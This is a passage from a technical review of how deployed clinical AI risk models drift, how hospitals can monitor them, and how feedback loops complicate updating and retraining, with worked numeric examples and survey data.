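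Davis and colleagues tested their kidney models only on stored records, so the models could not have altered the outcomes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four live systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives each system's AUROC and calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

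| System | AUROC: validation / first 6 months / later | Calibration slope: validation / first 6 months / later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened well before AUROC did. System D is an exception to Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration fails first. Its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still within the margin of error of 1. Hospitals should therefore track both calibration and AUROC.

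Some of the decline in Systems A and B may come from a feedback loop, in which staff act on the predictions and prevent some of the predicted events. System C provides clearer evidence because treatment cannot prevent a diagnosis. Its slope also fell, but by less.

Kopanitsa found that declining calibration was associated much more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in patients' demographics. Systems A and B were increasingly missing recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had yet to complete. This is only an association, found in unnamed systems at one organisation, but it is consistent with the silent trials, in which incomplete live data caused much of the drop in performance.

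### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues tried to detect drift without waiting for outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Each day, their neural network used 91 items, such as laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, to estimate whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use on data from 2019 and 2020.

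The detector runs the model on two groups of patients, such as an earlier group and one from the past two weeks, and measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. If the distance is larger than chance would normally produce between similar groups, the detector reports a shift.

The shift detector found shifts between younger and older patients, and among patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals, but none between men and women. It also flagged the drop in BNP and D-dimer testing, but not a switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but using two-week windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19.

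The researchers then used the recorded deaths to find out which shifts worsened the model's performance. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases. Subasri and colleagues examined many subgroups, so the largest of these falls are probably overstated.

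Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not work at academic ones, perhaps because community hospitals admitted more people from nursing homes. To adapt models to each site, the team tried transfer learning, which takes a model trained elsewhere and trains it further on local data. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both types of hospital. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model first trained only on community hospitals. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse for academic hospitals, and one hospital got its best results when the team left out another hospital's data.

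The team also found that retraining the model when the detector flagged a shift worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals. The best version tested 1,000 patient encounters at a time and retrained on the latest 60 days of data. Training for longer made the model fit recent patients too closely and lose what it had learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

The paper reports that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or lower, but the original model scored at least 0.75 in every diagnostic group the paper reports. The number may be a misprint or in another unit. The paper also describes no separate data for choosing the retraining settings, so part of the true gain may come from tuning them to those months. The study is good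 evidence that such a detector can find harmful shifts, but weaker evidence that automatic retraining repairs them.

### Shifts that leave the average alone

Two of the seven hospitals belong to Trillium Health Partners in Mississauga, near Toronto. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from that system, using a model that looks for 14 abnormalities. When COVID-19 arrived, a detector that compared both the images and the model's predictions detected a shift after some delay, but the model's average AUROC across the 14 abnormalities stayed flat.

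One reason is that COVID-19 was not among the 14, so a failure to recognise it could not show up in the AUROC. Changes in individual scores can also cancel out in an average. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual abnormalities changed more.

The detector also missed some changes. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered it, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 and over. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, it detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it never did. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

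An alarm that goes off while AUROC stays flat could be an early warning or a false alarm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) distinguishes between shifts that a detector can find, shifts that affect the model's task, and shifts that do harm, and asks what action each justifies. Kore and colleagues recommend using an alarm to trigger a new test of the model. This seems safer than retraining immediately, which could make a working model worse.

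### Models that held up

The Amsterdam blood-culture model's AUROC held steady throughout its year-long silent trial. According to El Arab and colleagues, the team also tracked admissions, patient mix and the share of cultures that were positive or contaminated. The stable AUROC is more convincing because the team also checked for changes in the patients and tests.

In the British heart surgery data, every model lost some performance between January 2017 and March 2019, but the best one lost too little net benefit to matter clinically. The researchers projected the same result to 2030, but they based that projection on only about two years of data.

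The VA has used its model for deaths in hospital for more than 15 years. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* reports that the VA recalibrates the model every year and has added variables. The VA uses it to compare hospitals, not to guide treatment. Its long use shows that a model can last with regular maintenance, not that a locked model would have lasted.

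### How to monitor a model

For every prediction the hypothetical ward alert makes, the hospital should log the model's version, the inputs exactly as the model received them, when each arrived, the predicted risk and whether the pager sounded. It should also log what the nurse did, any treatment and, later, the outcome. If the hospital keeps only the predicted risks, it cannot tell a change in its patients from a broken data feed.

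The hospital then needs to define a normal range. During its silent trial, the model flagged 135 of 1,000 patients, or 13.5%. In a month with 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves that share by about 1.1 percentage points. Control limits set three times that far from 13.5% run from about 10% to 17%, and a stable model's monthly share would fall outside them about once in 370 months. Limits set at only twice the 1.1 points catch smaller changes but give a false alarm about every 22 months. A hospital that used these narrower limits for 20 measures would get nearly one false alarm a month, and its staff might soon stop investigating them.

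Even the wider limits would catch a sudden failure. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) describe a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic. Staff then temporarily disabled it. The same rise would take the ward alert's rate to 19%.

Until patients' outcomes are known, a hospital can monitor only the model's inputs, its scores and staff responses. In Kopanitsa's study, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but a sepsis diagnosis took up to two weeks and an outpatient diagnosis up to eight weeks.

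Some outcomes are recorded only if someone looks for them, such as a cancer in a patient whom the software cleared. El Arab and colleagues describe a service, studied by Thomas and colleagues (2023), in which consultants gave cases a second reading and staff tracked patients who came back.

Kore and colleagues warn that if experts can check only a sample of cases, the sample has to reflect changes in the patient population. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month. It will find that the model is right 91% of the time. If women come to make up 90% of patients, the true figure drops to 81%, but the hospital will still measure 91% if it keeps checking 90 men and 10 women.

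Once outcomes are available, the hospital can check sensitivity. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from 80% to 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm (a one-sided test) and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of true cases it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29.

The hospital would issue an alert if the model had flagged 19 or fewer of 29 cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, finding 29 cases requires about 1,450 patients. At 1,000 patients a month, that takes about six weeks, plus the wait for outcomes. Detecting a fall to 70% would require about 109 cases, or 5,450 patients, which would take about five and a half months. Small declines can therefore go unnoticed for months even with perfect records.

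Calibration needs similar routine checks. Staff can sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups and compare predicted and observed outcome rates in each group. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) uses groups of equal size because very small groups give erratic results. A New York team checked its COVID-19 survival model on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new patients, and updated it whenever miscalibration passed a set limit. The updated versions always outperformed the originals, according to *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022).

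Overall figures can hide a decline in one group of patients. Davis, Dorn and colleagues followed three models over 1.7 million VA operations between 2013 and 2023. The accuracy of the model for pneumonia after surgery fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell more for Black patients. Recalibrating the model for everyone improved its accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained. Subgroup checks are also slow. In the sensitivity example, if a group makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital would need more than 14 months to see the 14,500 patients required to collect 29 cases from that group. Pooling data with other hospitals would help if they run the same version of the model.

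An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. Kopanitsa proposes investigating when quick signals appear, then using later outcomes to confirm whether performance fell. For the ward alert, the arrangement might look like this.

| What the hospital checks | When it can know | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs, failed runs | Within the hour | IT staff on duty |
| Share of patients flagged, spread of scores | Daily | Informatics team |
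| Unanswered alerts | Weekly | Senior nurse on the ward |
| Sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration | Weeks to months | Informatics team and a lead doctor |
| The same measures by subgroup | A year or more | Oversight committee |

The hospital should agree in advance on possible responses, such as repairing a data feed, changing the threshold, recalibrating the model or suspending it. Someone on duty at night also needs the authority to switch the alert off. Kopanitsa argues that developers cannot carry this responsibility alone, because many faults arise in the hospital's own systems and routines.

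### How often do models decay?

El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development. Their search returned 1,214 records, 628 after duplicates were removed, but only 18 studies were eligible. The 18 include silent trials, tests on other hospitals' data, surveys of governance, and simulations such as those by Subasri and colleagues and by Kore and colleagues. Most were not records of live systems, and judging by the review's descriptions, only about three clearly tracked the errors of software that clinicians were using.

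The reviewers did not systematically search regulatory databases, vendors' documents or hospitals' internal reports, where many monitoring records probably are. The VA kidney study is also not among the 18, so there is more research on drift than the review suggests, although that study did not follow a live system either.

These records are not enough to estimate how often clinical AI gets worse after deployment. All four of Kopanitsa's systems got worse, but even if they were a random sample of clinical AI, the true share of systems that get worse could be as low as 40%. They were not a random sample, since they came from one organisation and the study excluded systems that staff had retrained. Publication bias could work in either direction, because researchers may not publish uninteresting results about stable models and owners may not want to publicise failures. The answer also depends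 on the measure, since the kidney models' calibration got worse but their AUROC remained stable.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues had software recalibrate their three models whenever it detected worsening calibration. Over ten years, it updated the model that predicted death twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Eight of these 12 updates came in 2014, the first year after training, or in 2020, when the pandemic began. A yearly schedule would have meant 30 updates, many of them unnecessary, and could still have left a model uncorrected for months in 2020. These results support the advice in the 2017 kidney study to update when performance is changing quickly instead of only at fixed dates.

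## Theory and simulation of updating a deployed model

A hospital that finds its model's performance declining must decide how much of the model to change and which patients' records to use. Statisticians have worked out how to match the size of an update to the data available. Choosing the records is harder because once clinicians act on a model, their treatment changes the outcomes an updated model would learn from. Hospitals seldom update their models, and almost all the evidence on this problem comes from equations and simulations.

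### From a shifted intercept to a new model

Many risk models work with log odds, or logits, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The smallest useful update shifts the intercept, adding the same number to every patient's logit. Suppose the ward alert predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients of whom only 5% now deteriorate. The odds have fallen from 1:9 to 1:19, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 9/19, or about 0.47. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 3:7 and becomes about 17%, not the 15% that halving the risk would give.

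Rescaling also changes how far apart the predictions are:

logit(new risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(old risk).

A *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. The ward deterioration system that Kopanitsa followed needed this correction because its calibration slope had dropped to 0.71. With *a* = −0.42 and *b* = 0.7, a predicted risk of 20% stays the same, 5% rises to about 8%, and 50% falls to about 40%.

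Neither method changes how the model ranks patients, so a fallen AUROC needs a larger change.

| Update | What changes | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | One number | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
| Rescale | Two numbers | Risks that are also too extreme or too cautious |
| Refit some parameters | The weights of a few inputs, or a network's last layer | An input that no longer means what it did |
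| Retrain | Every parameter | Many changes at once |
| Replace | The inputs, the design or the outcome | A model that no longer suits the task |

Updates that re-estimate more parameters need more data. A hundred events are enough to estimate an intercept shift to within roughly 20% on the odds scale. If a team uses the same hundred events to re-estimate 40 weights, it has 2.5 events per weight, below the common rule of thumb of at least ten. The retrained model would fit chance patterns and could easily perform worse than the old one.

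A team can use a likelihood-ratio test to choose the smallest sufficient update. The test statistic is twice the amount by which a larger update raises the log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the outcomes that occurred. For example, refitting a regression model with ten inputs changes 11 numbers (the intercept and ten coefficients), and the statistic would exceed 19.7 by chance only 5% of the time. If the statistic is 30, the model needs some kind of update. If shifting the intercept alone accounts for 16 of the 30, the remaining 14 is below the cut-off of 18.3 for the ten coefficients, so the team changes only the intercept. Using this test tends to result in too small an update when there are few patients, and with a million patients it may lead to a full refit for a difference too small to matter.

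*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a 2026 review of diabetic kidney disease, recommends working upwards in the same order whenever performance crosses a preset limit. Tanner (2024) describes two routines for doing this, one proactive and one that reacts to signs of decline. Both could guard against decline when predicting five-year survival in cystic fibrosis over ten periods, but the five-year wait for outcomes limits how quickly either can respond.

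Update methods have no equally clear order for deep networks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. Controlled comparisons did not consistently favour freezing the model, adjusting part of it or retraining all of it. Only 24.5% of the studies had confirmed independent external validation, and only ten studies reported calibration or uncertainty. A hospital would therefore have to compare the options on its own images.

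### When a good alert looks bad

All these methods assume that the recorded outcomes are the right ones to learn from. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 50 events. The records then contain 20 deteriorations among 100 alerts. Positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 50% to 20%, and would appear to fall further if the treatment worked better, even though the model is as good as it was before.

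Retraining on these records makes the model itself faulty, because the new version learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital pages a nurse only when the estimated risk reaches 30%, it stops paging her about these patients, and the next year 50 in every 100 deteriorate. Retraining on that year's records restores the 50% estimate, and the cycle starts again. Keeping the old records in the training data delays the problem but does not prevent it. If the hospital adds an equally large set of new records each year, the estimate falls to 35% after one year, 30% after two and 27.5% after three, when the alerts stop.

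Even an intercept shift can do harm. Suppose the hospital had another 900 patients who triggered no alert, and 20 of them deteriorated. The model correctly predicted 70 events in total without alerts, but the hospital recorded 40 with them. Lowering every prediction to match the recorded total would underestimate the risk for the 900 patients whose care the alert never affected. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* and concluded that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration.

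One model can also spoil the data for another. Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York simulated this with 130,000 critical care admissions from two health systems. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes three scenarios, in which they retrained a model, introduced one model after another, or ran models at the same time. After retraining, a mortality model's specificity fell by between 9% and 39%, and no updating method maintained performance in every setting. If a model starts with 90% specificity, losing nine percentage points would nearly double its false alarms.

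The models in the simulation predicted death and acute kidney injury, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). These models could interfere with each other. If a kidney alert leads to treatment that also prevents deaths, the records will link failing kidneys with survival, and a mortality model trained on those records will underestimate the risk of death for patients who trigger no kidney alert. How much this matters in a real hospital depends on how often staff act on the alerts and how well the treatment works, and a simulation has to rely on assumptions about both.

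### False alarms that come true

Wrong predictions can corrupt the records in the opposite direction. If a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care. The patient then dies, and the record shows a correct prediction.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop using data from 31,269 intensive care patients in MIMIC, about 10% of whom died. They set each model to flag 20% of the patients who survived. In the main analysis, they assumed doctors always followed the model, so before each update they changed the recorded outcome of every wrongly flagged patient to death.

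A random forest updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated when there was no feedback loop, but did worse when there was one. Repeated updates raised the false positive rate of a logistic regression while its AUROC stayed level, because they raised patients' predicted risks without much changing how the patients ranked.

This was a deliberate worst case. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. Recorded mortality would therefore rise from 10% to 28%, which any intensive care unit would notice. The simulation is good evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of its likely size. The false positive rate generally rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

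In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested choices that engineers control. Setting the threshold for the best initial balance of sensitivity and positive predictive value gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave a better AUROC in later years. When the false positive rate was 20%, simple models deteriorated less than deep networks, which fitted the corrupted outcomes more closely. Having doctors reject half of the false alarms at random protected the model better than using a stricter threshold to halve the number of false alarms.

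The results also depended on how much old data the team kept. On a non-medical dataset about incomes, frequent updates did extra harm only if the team discarded old records as new ones arrived. In the 2020 simulation, refitting a model on only the past year's patients was among the worst methods. Yet in Toronto, Subasri and colleagues got their best results by retraining on the latest 60 days of data. Recent records are the best data to train on when the patients or the tests have changed, but the worst when the model itself has changed the outcomes. A hospital therefore needs to know why its data have changed before it decides how much old data to keep.

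Discarding every patient the model had flagged was the most effective practical remedy in both studies on the MIMIC data. Both studies tested it only for self-fulfilling false alarms, and the 2022 paper explicitly excludes events that staff prevent. Discarding the 100 flagged patients in the example would remove the misleading 20% figure, but it would also remove nearly all the recent evidence about high-risk patients. As Adam and colleagues point out, a silent trial cannot reveal damage from the feedback loop, because the loop starts only when clinicians see the model's output.

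### Higher AUROC, more deaths

A model can also do lasting harm without any update. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. The hospital builds an accurate model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

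The effect on the AUROC is clear with some hypothetical numbers, for 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients have died, but the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would count this as a success.

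A change in AUROC can mean harm or benefit, depending on who received treatment before the model was introduced and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case.

| Before the model | Patients treated now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody treated | Those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
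| Everyone treated | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

A deterioration alert that prompts a new treatment belongs in the last row. If the treatment works, high-risk patients do nearly as well as everyone else, and the alert's AUROC falls. Removing the alert because its AUROC fell would then hurt patients.

The table holds only if a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients has not changed. Few hospitals meet all three conditions. The researchers recommend the table for reviewing models that went into use without proper testing, not for judging new ones.

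They also prove, in the same setting, that if a model was calibrated on past patients and is still calibrated after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference to outcomes. In the earlier example, a model that predicts a 50% risk can remain calibrated only if half of the flagged patients still deteriorate, which means the alert has not reduced the number who do. This complicates the proposal by Fosset and colleagues to keep monitoring a model while its calibration stays within agreed limits, because calibration might move outside those limits when an alert works and stay within them when it doesn't. The limits still make sense for a model whose predictions barely affect the outcome, such as a bed forecast.

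A self-fulfilling prediction can also conceal medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receives it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that such predictions hinder learning even when they do not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the record does not show whether continued treatment could have saved that patient.

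### Recovering the outcomes that treatment hides

A hospital that monitors a model like this has to choose between observational and interventional data. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, call this choice one of the main decisions in designing a monitoring plan. Observational data come from ordinary care and are more convenient to collect. Interventional data require the hospital to deliberately change some patients' care, for example by hiding the model's output.

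Hiding the output for randomly chosen patients gives the most trustworthy answer, but it harms some of those patients. Suppose the alert flags 100 patients a month and the hospital withholds ten of those alerts. Five of the ten patients deteriorate, but only two would have if treated, so withholding the alerts causes three avoidable deteriorations a month, or 36 a year. After a year the hospital has data on 120 untreated patients, which shows only that the alert's true positive predictive value is probably between 41% and 59%. The hospital could do less harm by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about the sickest patients. As with micro-randomisation, withholding alerts is hard to defend once good evidence shows that they help.

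Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that takes the alert away from nobody. The hospital estimates how much the treatment lowers risk, then compares the share of patients treated before and after the model arrived. Multiplying each share by the treatment's effect and taking the difference gives the model's effect on the overall event rate, *E*. The positive predictive value the alert would have had without the treatment it prompted is then

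observed positive predictive value − *E* ÷ share of patients flagged.

In the earlier example, the model flagged 100 of 1,000 patients. The hospital treated 5% of patients before the alert and now treats 15%, and treatment lowers risk by 30 percentage points on average. *E* is therefore −0.30 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05, or −0.03. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 50%, which matches the true value. A similar correction raises sensitivity from an apparent 50% to 71%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts.

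When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points in simulations, the observed sensitivity was about 40% too low and the observed positive predictive value about 65% too low. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

The method's accuracy depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose the model has got worse, so that only 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the treatment prevents 20 of those events instead of 30. The hospital again records 20 events. If it still assumes that treatment lowers risk by 30 percentage points, it will calculate a positive predictive value of 50% and miss the decline. Estimating the effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and nobody can confirm that no such factor is missing. The method also allows only one prediction per patient,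 so it can't be used for an alert that recalculates risk every hour.

A simpler approach is to record the treatment and add it to the model as an input. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so treatment is often associated with bad outcomes in the records, and the model may predict a higher risk for anyone who receives it. Researchers can instead build a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without treatment. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, this requires either large, detailed randomised trials or records with no important gaps.

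Giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced is easier and doesn't change anyone's care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests doing this for predictions that further treatment is pointless, but acknowledges that the model would have less data to learn from. A team with a large dataset could look for patients whose doctors had no prediction, or who received treatment despite a prediction that they would do poorly. But doctors who override a prediction may have noticed a hopeful sign that isn't in the record, so their patients may do better than others with the same predicted risk.

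Whichever method a hospital chooses, it has to know whose care the model influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly set up a way to track these patients. This is easy for drugs and tests, which the record system already timestamps, but hard when a nurse checks on a patient more often. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction. This would measure the model's influence directly, but hospitals could do it for only a random fraction of cases without disrupting clinicians' work.

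A sensible hospital would use the causal correction as a routine check and withhold alerts briefly, and only when the check gives real cause for doubt. It should not retrain a model on outcomes that the model has helped to change unless it can account for the treatment.

### Adapting a model to a new hospital

A hospital that adopts someone else's model can often adjust it before any clinician sees its output. At that stage, the model has not yet influenced the hospital's records, and the main difficulty is having too few labelled cases. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automates this work for medical images. The software inspects the model and a sample of local images, then uses a language model to choose which adjustments to try, from matching image brightness to retraining part of the network. It compares each adjusted version with the original using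 fixed rules, and keeps the original unless the evidence favours a change.

For outlining organs or tumours, the researchers used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the software's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 labelled local images, the average score across ten transfers to new data rose from 0.48 to 0.77, and the score did not fall in any of them. These results may be optimistic, because images from the same patient could appear both among the 20 and in the test set.

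In one case, the software correctly kept a model that outlines the spleen on CT scans. The model already scored 0.951 at the new site, and none of the tested updates improved on it. In another case, the software missed a large improvement to a different spleen model, which scored only 0.386 on scans taken without contrast dye. An adapted version did much better on the ten test scans but gained only 0.028 on the two scans used for the decision. The software kept the old model because the rules required a gain of 0.05.

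An eye-imaging case shows a weakness in those rules. The original model scored zero. Training on a single labelled image would have raised the score to 0.560, but with only one label, the software used it to compare ready-made adjustments instead of training on it, and kept the original model. Caution makes sense when a model scores 0.951, but at zero there is no performance to protect. The evidence required for a change should depend on how well the current model works.

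Some updates accepted under the rules also made performance worse. In one chest X-ray task, results on 12 labelled cases favoured an adapted model with an AUROC of 0.617 over the original, which had 0.788. Of 52 decisions about classification models, nine made performance worse, compared with 13 when the researchers simply chose the candidate that scored highest on the labelled cases. A hospital using this software would therefore still need to test the chosen model on a separate set of local patients.

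The paper reports seven "verified" deployments of public models, which means only that the exported software reproduced its own earlier predictions. Some of these deployments moved a model from CT to MRI scans, and one adapted version scored 0.23, too low for a radiologist to rely on its outlines. Hospitals would be wise to use the software's option to block delivery of any model that scores below a set minimum. The computing took at most 17 minutes on one graphics processor, so labelling by experts probably takes more time.

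### Locked models and dynamic deployment

Each update so far produces a model that stays fixed until the next update. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that this approach suits language models poorly. A language model can behave differently when users change their prompts, even if its parameters stay the same. Results also depend on the screen design and how staff use the tool. Hospitals may also soon run many models that affect one another.

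Under a proposal called dynamic deployment, the model keeps changing while it is in use. The system under test includes the users, the interface and the method of updating as well as the model. The system adapts in response to signals such as readmissions, the time doctors spend on each note, expert reviews and users' ratings. Adapting can mean retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, adding safeguards or training staff. The hospital monitors the whole system continuously and does not try to work out how much each part contributes. A locked model is the special case with all of this feedback switched off.

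As a precedent, they cite early drug trials in which a statistical model assigns patients to treatment groups and learns from each result. The comparison is weaker than it looks because doctors on a ward choose the treatment themselves, partly in response to the model's output. In the trials, the protocol determines who gets which treatment, so statisticians know why each patient received it.

Evaluating the whole system is a good way to find out whether it helps patients, especially with a control group that goes without it, but it is not enough for deciding what the model should learn. If staff prevented a readmission because of a warning, the outcome would count as evidence that the warning was wrong. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, the false positive rate rose fastest for the method closest to continuous learning, which makes a small adjustment based only on the latest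 batch of patients. User ratings have a similar flaw, since a model that learns from approval may learn to write what doctors already believe.

Locking a deployed model lets everyone know which version is running, so a hospital can apply a trial's results to that version and trace a fault to it. But locking does not keep performance constant, as the decline in Kopanitsa's four systems showed.

Rosenthal and colleagues describe limits to their proposal. Patient outcomes matter most but are the hardest signal to collect, and hospitals would have to pay for the infrastructure. Tasks with a predictable structure, such as diagnosis from images, would benefit less from continual learning than writing notes would. For surgical robots and systems that no human supervises, its risks might outweigh its benefits.

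Their proposal is most convincing for work that clinicians can check immediately. A doctor who corrects a drafted note supplies a fairly reliable label the same day, and the draft has not changed what the patient said. For models that warn of preventable events, the simulations support releasing a series of locked versions, each tested silently before release.

### When the vendor changes the model

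A hospital that uses a language model through a vendor's online service may not control which version it uses. Rosenthal and colleagues list switching to a newer version as one way for a system to adapt, but the vendor can also make the switch. They add that many leading models are closed, so customers cannot adjust the parameters. If a new version behaves differently, the hospital can change its instructions or safeguards but cannot recalibrate the model itself.

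An updated model can be more accurate overall and still make errors the old one didn't. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 study of machine learning in general, points out that developers usually judge an update by its average performance. Suppose the old version handles 90 of 100 cases correctly and the new one handles 93. The new version might fix eight of the old errors and make five new ones. Clinicians might be slower to notice those five because they had learned to trust the tool in such cases. Software that uses the model's output can also fail, for instance if it looks for the word "urgent" and the new version writes "high priority".

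Gu and colleagues gave four language models the same task of adapting a spleen model from CT to MRI scans, with the same data, tools and rules. Three chose the same kind of adjustment and one chose another, and the resulting Dice scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.230. They ran each language model only once, so chance may explain the differences in score, but replacing the language model did change the resulting imaging model. They used a single dated version of GPT-5.2 for most of their other experiments, so other researchers can know exactly which version they tested.

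A hospital can protect itself from errors introduced by a new version of a model by asking for a dated version and keeping a fixed set of local cases with agreed answers. Before switching, staff run both versions on the set and read every case where the answers differ. If the new version introduces an error in 1% of cases, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the error occurs once in 1,000 cases, the set needs about 3,000 cases for the same chance.

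Testing on a fixed set of cases cannot show how clinicians will respond to a new style of advice, and vendors eventually withdraw old versions. A contract should therefore require notice of any change and a period when both versions are available, so that the hospital can run the new version on current patients, with its output hidden from clinicians, before anyone relies on it.

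## Hospital surveys and regulatory records

A hospital that wants to test a vendor's new version before relying on it needs people who can run the test. Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test them on local data, but their survey answers don't show who ran the tests or what the results were. Public files on authorised devices often contain no clinical evidence that could substitute for those results.

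### What hospitals report

Each year the American Hospital Association sends US hospitals a questionnaire for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT. Among non-federal general hospitals, 2,547 (58%) replied in 2023 and 2,253 (51%) in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share using predictive AI in their record systems rose from 66% to 71%. The definition of predictive AI includes older statistical scores, so some of these tools don't use machine learning.

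The survey's weights correct for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that replied and those that did not, but they can't correct for differences in interest in AI. If hospitals that didn't reply were half as likely to use such models as those that did, the true figure for 2024 would be about 54%.

Hospitals with predictive models also reported what share of those models had been evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. The answers for 2024 follow.

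| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
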